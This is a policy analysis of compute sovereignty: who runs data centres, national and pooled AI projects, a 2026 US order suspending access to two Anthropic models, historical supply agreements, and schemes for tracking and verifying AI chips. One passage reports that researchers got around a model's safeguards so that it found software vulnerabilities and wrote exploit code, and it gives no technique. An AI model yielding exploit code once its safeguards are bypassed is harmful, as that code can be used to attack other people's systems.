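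The Oxford researchers consider a country most sovereign in compute when domestic companies run the data centres within its borders. Only the United States, China and a few European countries met that standard in 2025. This result is partly due to the method, because the nine cloud companies studied are all American, Chinese or European.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines who operates 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies run only 18% of the projects, but those projects account for 48% of the $360 billion of investment, and 56% of the investment in projects with reported AI uses. The researchers could confirm domestic operators for only 11% of the total. The operator's nationality matters because the US government can give orders to American companies even when their machines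 are abroad.

Richardson and colleagues also estimated how much of the world's computing capacity American law might reach. They added 48% of the 46% located outside the United States to the 54% located inside it, for a total of 76%. They could not identify the operators for 36% of the investment. If American companies also ran all of that, the total would be 93%. Epoch AI's newer figures for AI chips alone give a similar result. If American companies run 56% of the compute outside the United States and China, American law can reach 72% plus about 10%, or 82%.

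These estimates are rough because the researchers stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, used investment as a stand-in for computing power and probably missed many Chinese projects. Legal authority over an operator also doesn't guarantee its home government control, because the host government could order the operator to do the opposite. Using a domestic operator would not free a country from American rules either. Every AI project whose chips the researchers could identify used American designs.

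### Building national capacity

Many governments are funding their own AI projects. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 such projects in 67 countries by June 2026, up from one in January 2023. Most are for infrastructure such as data centres. Forty percent of the countries have only one project, and the ten largest spenders account for about 90% of the money that governments have disclosed.

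India has 11 projects, more than any other country. It subsidises a shared pool of chips through the IndiaAI Mission, whose budget is more than 103 billion rupees (a little over $1 billion), according to *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The budget also has to cover models and education, but even if India spent all of it on H200s at $30,000 each, it could buy only about 35,000. The AI Diffusion Framework would have allowed India the equivalent of 49,900 H100s, so the budget would have limited this programme before the quota did. South Korea has announced a plan with Nvidia for more than 260,000 chips.

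Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* doubts that scattered national projects costing a few billion dollars each will change much, because five American companies expect to spend over $700 billion in 2026. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the IndiaAI Mission's whole budget in about 14 hours.

A country can train useful models with a modest number of chips. A group led by SK Telecom in South Korea trained a model with 519 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training) on at most 1,536 H200s in about 73 days. With 35,000 such chips, India could run more than 20 projects of that size at once. CNAS finds that all the national models trained from scratch lag far behind the best models, but some do particular jobs well. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted the national model Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the adapted version does this better than one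 of Meta's models.

The European Union wants to build more data centres and control who runs them. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act and a second Chips Act. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*, the cloud proposal has four levels of sovereignty, with requirements for European ownership and location that depend on how sensitive the infrastructure is. The proposal aims to keep non-European companies from running cloud infrastructure for sensitive work. That would deal with the foreign operators Richardson and colleagues describe, but European operators would still have to buy American-designed chips.

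The restriction could also leave some European users worse off. *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026), from the International Center for Law & Economics, a free-market think tank, argues that the best models have become much more valuable than merely good ones. If the rules kept the best American models off sensitive European systems, users of those systems would lose that extra value.

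Europe has to build quickly just to keep its present share of the world's AI data centre capacity. *Europe 2031* projects that European capacity will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 by 2031. The world total would rise from about 30 gigawatts in early 2026 to 370, so Europe would still have only slightly more than 5%.

### Pooling between countries

Countries can save money by sharing chips that each needs for only part of the year. Suppose five countries each need 1,000 chips for ten weeks a year. If they took turns, they could share 1,000 chips instead of buying 5,000.

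The University of Cape Town is starting such a pool for African researchers with a grant of 71 million rand ($4.2 million), according to CNAS. The university aims to have about 100 users in the first year and 300 by the third, at five or more institutions. The whole grant would buy at most 140 H200s at $30,000 each, less than a tenth of the number that trained the Korean model. The European Union has more money for pooling. Its joint supercomputing body, EuroHPC, is helping to fund a $97 million centre for health AI in Spain.

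Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes pooled compute as a fallback that would let countries reverse their dependence on foreign suppliers. A pool whose members take turns may be too small for this. If a supplier cut off all five countries in the example at once, they would need 5,000 chips but have only 1,000. The members would also depend on the country hosting the machines, since its government could keep them for itself in an emergency.

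### Aligning with a supplier

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists four strategies for countries outside the United States and China: align with one of the two AI superpowers, specialise in part of the supply chain, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. The clearest case of alignment is the United Arab Emirates, which obtained favourable American licences after offering investment and military support.

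Abu Dhabi's government now has a "sovereign" AI cloud with more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and a budget of $3.54 billion. Sensitive government data stays in the emirate, but the American company Oracle runs the service. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that such products increase local control but often shift a country's dependence on foreign suppliers rather than end it.

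American cloud companies can make spying harder by offering confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data hidden even from the cloud company. They offer it in countries including Brazil, India and South Africa, according to CNAS (2026). It may be too expensive for some markets, and it doesn't stop the company from switching the service off.

### Malaysia's foreign tenants

Malaysia hosts a lot of computing power, but much of it serves foreign companies. Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls* that the country had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity within a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Some of it belongs to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, and Chinese companies rent a large part of the rest. In the Oxford census of October 2023, Malaysia had one public cloud region, which offered only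 Nvidia's V100 chip.

A host country can earn money from land, electricity and construction without any say over who supplies the chips or rents them. The American rule of November 2026 threatens this business because it restricts both new chips for Malaysia and large-scale rentals to Chinese companies. A Malaysian operator would still need a licence for new chips even if it replaced its Chinese tenants with local ones.

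Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or other setbacks for 30% of projects in Malaysia even before this rule, compared with 12% of projects in the whole sample.

Malaysia has legal authority over the chips already in Johor, where ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent roughly a million H100-equivalents. If Malaysia required operators to reserve 1% of that capacity for local universities and hospitals, those institutions would get the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s, far more than the Cape Town grant could buy. Southeast Asia has had spare capacity since the November rule, so some operators might welcome local customers, though they would resist such a requirement in a tight market.

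### The order on Fable and Mythos

Many users rent a finished AI model instead of chips, which makes them dependent on the company that runs the model. Anthropic released two versions of one such model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defence against cyberattacks.

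Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

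The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government published no criteria for judging the danger. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

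The order also applied export law in a new way. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The Commerce Department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but it applied the order to foreigners from every country. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

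On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also blocks a larger number of harmless requests.

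*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and usually had no remedy under their contracts. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. The paper compares the episode to satellite navigation. The United States could deny others its GPS signal, and that possibility was enough to make Europe, though an ally, build its own system, Galileo.

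An AI equivalent of Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, would be harder to sustain. Navigation satellites stay useful for many years, but the cost of training a leading AI model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. If Europe matched the best American model in 2027, it would need a much larger budget to match that model's successor in 2028.

Commentaries from the Washington think tanks CEPA and the Stimson Center (*We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*) predicted that the order would push customers towards other suppliers, including Chinese ones. It is too early to confirm this. The share of national AI projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% in CNAS's latest count, but that count ends in June 2026, so the order can explain little of the change. CNAS (2026) had already reported in February that many countries were hedging against American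 restrictions.

### Who can rely on renting

Renting compute suits users such as a university laboratory or a retailer. They pay only for what they use, can get newer chips than their government might buy, and can usually switch to another model if they lose access to one. When Anthropic's customers lost access in June 2026, they could move to its older models the same day.

A hospital network or tax office may need a fallback that nobody abroad can switch off. It could run an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, on its own chips. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each, so ten of Nvidia's B300 chips could hold them. Serving many users would take more chips, but even a small country could afford such a fallback. The Chinese government could stop later versions from being released abroad, but it could not withdraw copies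 already downloaded.

Whether a fallback is worth buying depends mostly on how long a cut-off might last. Suppose the fallback costs $2 million a year and the chance of a cut-off is 10% a year. If the cut-off lasted 19 days, the fallback would pay for itself only if each day without the service cost more than about $1.05 million. If it lasted a year, about $55,000 a day would be enough. The 10% is an assumption, since one episode is weak evidence of how often cut-offs will happen.

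Having a second American supplier may protect customers less than they expect. On the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos, another American developer limited its newest models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

Teams that defend networks against cyberattacks have the most to lose if they are cut off from American models, because open-weight models are much weaker at this work. British and American government testers gave models a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller difference. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments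 to negotiate guarantees of access to the best models. These guarantees would have to bind the US government as well as the companies, since Anthropic had no choice about cutting off its customers.

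## Could a binding agreement be built and enforced?

A guarantee that obliged the American government to keep supplying its allies would be unusual, but governments have agreed before to share scarce goods and to withhold sensitive ones, usually without a binding treaty.

### Sharing metals and oil

The closest precedent for dividing up a scarce industrial input is the International Materials Conference, which worked in Washington from 1951 to 1953. Raw materials ran short after the Korean War broke out, and the shortage got worse when Chinese troops joined in, according to *International Materials Conference* (1951). The United States restricted sulphur exports to protect its own reserves, which added to its allies' difficulties. Britain needed 112,000 tons for the first quarter of 1951 but got just over 80,000, according to the British government's *Economic Survey*, so it cut most users'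 supplies by 30%.

Twenty-seven countries took part in the International Materials Conference, which had seven committees for different commodities, each with about a dozen of the main producing and consuming countries (*The International Materials Conference*). The committees drew up plans to divide total production, taking account of each country's needs for defence, stockpiles and essential civilian use. The conference owned no materials and could not force anyone to comply. It was up to governments to carry out the plans, and they mostly did.

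Britain's allocation for the last quarter of 1951 was 102,300 tons of sulphur and 91,960 tons of copper. The government expected to receive all of the sulphur but only 83,900 tons of the copper, according to *Raw materials UK allocation* in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. The sulphur allocation was about a quarter more than Britain had received at the start of the year under American controls alone, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same supplies. Committees stopped work as shortages eased. Six materials were still under allocation in November 1952 (Hansard, 1952), and the conference closed the next year.

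Chips, like these metals, have few producers, whose governments already license exports. But a committee could estimate how much copper a country needed from what its factories had used before. AI companies want as much compute as they can afford, so a chip committee would have no such figure to start from. The conference's members were also mostly on the same side in a war, and neither the Soviet Union nor China took part.

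Governments accepted much firmer duties over oil. Members of the International Energy Agency (IEA), founded in 1974 after the Arab oil embargo, must hold stocks equal to 90 days of net imports. If the group loses at least 7% of its supply, a treaty formula determines who owes oil to whom.

Suppose two members each use 100 units. One imports all 100, while the other imports 50 and produces the rest. If they lose 20 units between them, each must cut its use by 7%, to 93. They now need 186 units and have 180, so they draw the other 6 from their stocks in proportion to their imports: 4 from the larger importer and 2 from the smaller. The larger importer is then entitled to 89 units of the remaining supply and the smaller to 91. If only 85 reach the larger importer, the other country owes it 4.

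The IEA never used this formula in its first 50 years. Instead, it coordinated releases from stocks, which required less of its members. Enforcement was also weak. Australia fell below the 90-day requirement in 2012 and stayed there for years without a penalty.

A similar formula for chips would favour the countries that already had the most. If it followed past use, the United States, where 72% of recent AI compute is located, would be entitled to roughly that share of new supply. Stockpiles would also be less useful than for oil, because AI chips become outdated quickly. But a cut-off in supply would be less urgent, since existing chips keep working.

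### Withholding technology

From 1950 to 1994, Western governments kept computers, machine tools and other technology from the Soviet bloc through an informal committee in Paris known as COCOM. It had 17 members by the end. No treaty bound them, but they agreed on common lists of restricted items, and each could veto another's request to sell one. Each government licensed its own exporters.

The United States imposed the heaviest punishment for violations of COCOM's export controls. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers, with controllers from a Norwegian company. Congress later barred Toshiba Machine's products from the US market for three years. COCOM closed after the Soviet Union collapsed, and the looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it.

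Chips are the kind of technology COCOM was built to control, and fewer companies make the best ones. But a new COCOM would cost its members much more than the original did. The Soviet bloc was a small customer for most Western companies, while ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. China can also retaliate by restricting exports of magnets and minerals.

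The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed in response to India's 1974 test of a nuclear device and now has 48 members, including China. Its members agree not to export certain nuclear goods unless the buyer accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The guidelines are not legally binding, and national licensing offices apply them. The group is still operating, although the United States persuaded it to exempt India in 2008.

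Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each of the dual-use goods this group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. That should make chips easier to control. What buyers do with them is harder to check, because a chip that trains a dangerous model can be identical to one that recommends videos. Inspectors can tell power station fuel from bomb material by measuring enrichment, since power stations mostly use uranium enriched to less than 5% and bombs need about 90%.

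### The chip agreement of 1986

An earlier agreement, made in 1986 between Japan and the United States, dealt with chips themselves. American memory makers were accusing Japanese rivals of selling below cost. Japan promised to prevent this, monitor its companies' export prices and help foreign companies sell more chips in Japan. A side letter mentioned a 20% foreign share of the Japanese market within five years.

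The US-Japan semiconductor agreement bound both governments, but only the United States had an effective way to punish the other. In April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods because he judged that Japan was not complying. The foreign share of Japan's chip market passed 20% in late 1992, and the agreement lapsed in 1996.

Outsiders paid part of the cost of the chip agreement between the United States and Japan. Memory chips became scarce and expensive in 1988, which hurt computer makers and helped Samsung, then a newcomer. The European Community complained that Japan's monitoring affected the prices Europeans paid, and a trade panel ruled largely in its favour. A bargain between Washington and Beijing could shift costs onto other countries in the same way. But Japan, which relied on the United States for its defence, did not retaliate, whereas China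 probably would.

### What new agreements would require

Belfield proposes a set of institutions that would build on one another. Each government would first require its own AI companies to report planned training runs of the largest models, protect those models from theft and share safety test results. An International AI Agency would set common standards, check that states met them and help spread the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members could export large quantities of the best chips only to states the agency had found compliant. The United States and its allies might also train the most advanced models together in a joint public-private project.

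The agreement would cover only the most advanced AI chips, about one in every 400,000 chips. A state that broke the rules would receive no new ones until it complied again. This penalty would work slowly because the state could keep using the chips it already had. If the world's stock kept doubling every nine months, the state's share would fall by half in nine months and by three-quarters in eighteen.

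*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter plan, with a "Compute Pause Button" that could stop any training run above an agreed size. States would cap chip production, license buyers, check customers' identities and keep a worldwide registry. Chips would contain tamper-proof limits on how much computing they could do, and authorities would seize illegal chips. An expert panel could revise the size threshold for training runs as training methods improved.

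An agreement that capped the computing power used in training could require inspectors to monitor quite small sites. Al Ramiah and colleagues say that regulatory proposals often include a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations. An H100 chip can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and training typically uses perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, 5,000 H100s would reach the ceiling in about two months.

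Both plans aim mainly to make AI safer, and their rules on who gets chips serve that aim. But if production were capped, governments would have to decide who received the output, as the materials conference did for sulphur.

Proposals to share compute with poorer countries are based on need. The United Nations' advisory body on AI recommended a global fund in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The fund would accept money or computing time and provide shared machines for developers in countries without enough compute. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has since set a target of $3 billion. That would buy 100,000 H200 chips at $30,000 each. The five largest American spenders would spend the same amount in about a day and a half in 2026.

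Contributions to the fund would be voluntary, but a binding agreement could reserve a share of chip production each year. One percent of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026 is 230,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice what the fund could buy. The recipients would still need electricity and data centres, and someone would have to pay Nvidia for the chips.

### Checking where the chips are

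A registry is the simplest tool. Each chip would have a unique number, and every seller and buyer would report when it changed hands. If a chip disappeared, the last registered holder would be responsible. A registry might have revealed earlier that about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips were missing, though it could not have shown where they went. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That list leaves out Huawei, so it would suit an agreement among American allies better than one with China.

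Inspectors can test a registry by checking a random sample of chips. If 1% of the registered chips are missing, an inspector who checks for 300 chips chosen at random from the registry has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, because the chance that all 300 are present is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Inspections must come at short notice so that the operator can't borrow chips to replace the missing ones before the visit.

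Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could start inspections at once if they agreed to let inspectors in. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Because secret data centres may be hard to find, Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for hidden sites. Several small sites can train a model together over a network, so inspectors who watched only the largest sites could miss some training.

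A server could also check a chip's location remotely by sending it a message and timing the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, and no signal can go faster. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within two thousandths of a second, it must be within 300 kilometres, so it could be in Johor. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 thousandths of a second. A slow network can make a nearby chip seem far away, but a distant chip can seem close only if someone steals the secret key that identifies it, which would let another device in Johor answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

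The US Chip Security Act would make such checks part of American law. Nvidia's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

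Eastland reports that on 3 December 2026 the last congressional leader whose approval the bill needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. The measure was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Commerce could choose remote location checks, or it could settle for site audits or companies' own statements. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits, which might give a smuggler time to prepare. Rehman has no legal training, but the random-sampling example supports the objection.

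Location checks under this law would cover only exported chips. An international agreement would probably also have to cover chips inside the United States, where most of them are, or other governments would have little reason to accept checks on their own chips.

### Checking what the chips do

It is harder to find out whether a known data centre is training a forbidden model. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester rates 20 technical methods by readiness and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Software can use signs such as power consumption to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

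One promising method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Chips training a large model must exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' questions requires little more than text going in and out. Inspectors could, for example, allow fast links within groups of 128 chips but only slow links between groups. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and on-site inspectors to make sure nobody adds cables.

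A more ambitious idea is to have chips count their own operations and stop at a limit. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its activity, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an operator could tamper with them. One proposed design adds 10,000 small security blocks to a chip. At 40,000 transistors each, they would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Space is therefore not an obstacle, but nobody has a working prototype.

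| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | Who rents how many chips | In use for billing |
| Monitoring electricity use | Where large sites are | Usable now, but can't identify AI training alone |
| Chip registry | Who is responsible for each chip | Possible with company records; no worldwide registry exists |
| Inspections and cameras | Whether declared chips are present | Possible now if governments allow access |
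| Remote location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Nvidia reportedly considers them feasible; keys need better protection |
| Limits on connections | Whether chips could train a large model together | Minor changes, plus access to the site |
| Operation counters that resist tampering | How much computing a chip has done | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 more to spread |

If work on tamper-resistant counters began at the end of 2026, they would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Rapid growth would help by shrinking the share of older chips. At the current rate of doubling, chips made before a requirement took effect would provide only about 6% of the world's computing power three years later. But that 6% would equal all the computing power that existed when the requirement began, so inspectors would still have to watch those chips.

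Ansari suggests aiming for hardware that reveals tampering rather than hardware that nobody can break, since nuclear inspectors also rely on detecting tampering. Ansari also warns that by the time these tools are developed, a few firms may not dominate chipmaking for much longer. Once many countries can make advanced chips, a small group of manufacturers can no longer build the checks into every chip.

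### Evasion

An agreement that denied chips to some countries would encourage smuggling, as the export controls already do, and would give those countries a reason to train models with less computing power. Belfield noted in 2024 that most assessments found smuggling to be small, but Epoch AI has since put its median estimate at 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents.

Smuggled chips are about 3% of the world's compute. A scheme for dividing chips fairly could tolerate that much smuggling, but a ban on large training runs could not. If someone gathered 660,000 H100s in one place, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in less than five days. Smugglers have spread their chips among many buyers, but a small fraction of those chips would be enough to complete a forbidden run within a few months.

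Technical checks would not have to catch everything. Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers, which can expose many kinds of violation. A secret training project needs skilled people as well as chips, and any of those people might reveal it. These methods would probably work less well in countries that punish leaks severely.

### What China would want

Beijing doesn't appear to have published terms for a chip agreement, so they have to be inferred from its other demands. Its WTO complaint challenges the American controls as a whole. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told The Straits Times, in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, that China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". China would therefore probably ask for access to chipmaking machines as well as chips, and for inspections in the United States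 on the same terms as in China.

It would also be unlikely to accept limits based on present shares, which would leave it with about a seventh as much compute as the United States has within its borders. In 1922 Japan accepted a treaty that limited its battleship fleet to three-fifths the size of America's, and it renounced the treaty twelve years later.

Belfield thinks an agency of American allies that excludes China is more likely, and expects China to regard the chip agreement as hostile. The counterargument is that the agreement would at least offer China a way to earn access, whereas the export controls cut it off. This argument is weaker than it was in 2024, because since January 2026 China has been able to apply for H200s without accepting international inspections, and Beijing itself has held many of them back. Chips are a weak reward for a government that is trying to do without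 them. Chipmaking machines might be a stronger reward, but they are what Washington least wants to sell.

Countries might accept inspections. The Soviet Union refused them for much of the Cold War, and the arms agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and each side's own other means of observation. But in 1987 the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to let inspectors watch the gates of each other's missile plants. Even an agreement with good inspections can fail. The United States withdrew from the 1987 treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

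### Why suppliers might refuse

The United States can now tighten or loosen its chip rules in days, and a binding agreement would take away much of that freedom. In Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to CNA. Chip companies would also worry that foreign inspectors might learn their secrets. The American pharmaceutical industry raised this objection to inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s, and the treaty still has no inspections.

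Companies' secrets are the easier problem, because inspectors could check randomly chosen racks without seeing what customers run on them. The loss of freedom is harder to address. In Clayton and colleagues' model, a supplier can gain by limiting its own demands, because customers then have less reason to seek other suppliers. In 2026, however, buyers were waiting for every advanced chip, so Washington had little reason to fear losing customers. It would have more reason to bind itself if the shortage ended or Huawei began to export large numbers of good chips.

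Allied suppliers may have more to gain. The Japanese, South Koreans, Taiwanese and Dutch are already fighting the MATCH Act, and a successor to COCOM that made decisions jointly could give them a say they now lack.

### What governments are discussing

Official talks on AI have so far focused on the behaviour of AI systems. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe almost the same terms, and neither mentions chips.

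Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). In an interview after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. He also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The United States is evidently treating AI safety and chip supply as separate issues.

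Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the Nvidia scandal had probably made the safety talks less likely, because Beijing sees an internal fight in Washington and doesn't know whom to talk to.

Britain wants a wider agreement, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to have a "Manchester Compact" on AI signed at a summit in November 2027, when Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four aims for the compact, none of which concerns who gets chips or compute: human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI does good.

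The British plan would need support from Washington and Beijing, since the G20 works by consensus. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Independent checks on developers would still be a step towards Belfield's scheme, which begins with domestic rules and common standards and later adds conditions on chip exports. The scheme could take a long time to build. The IAEA opened in 1957, but governments did not agree on its model for full inspections until the early 1970s.
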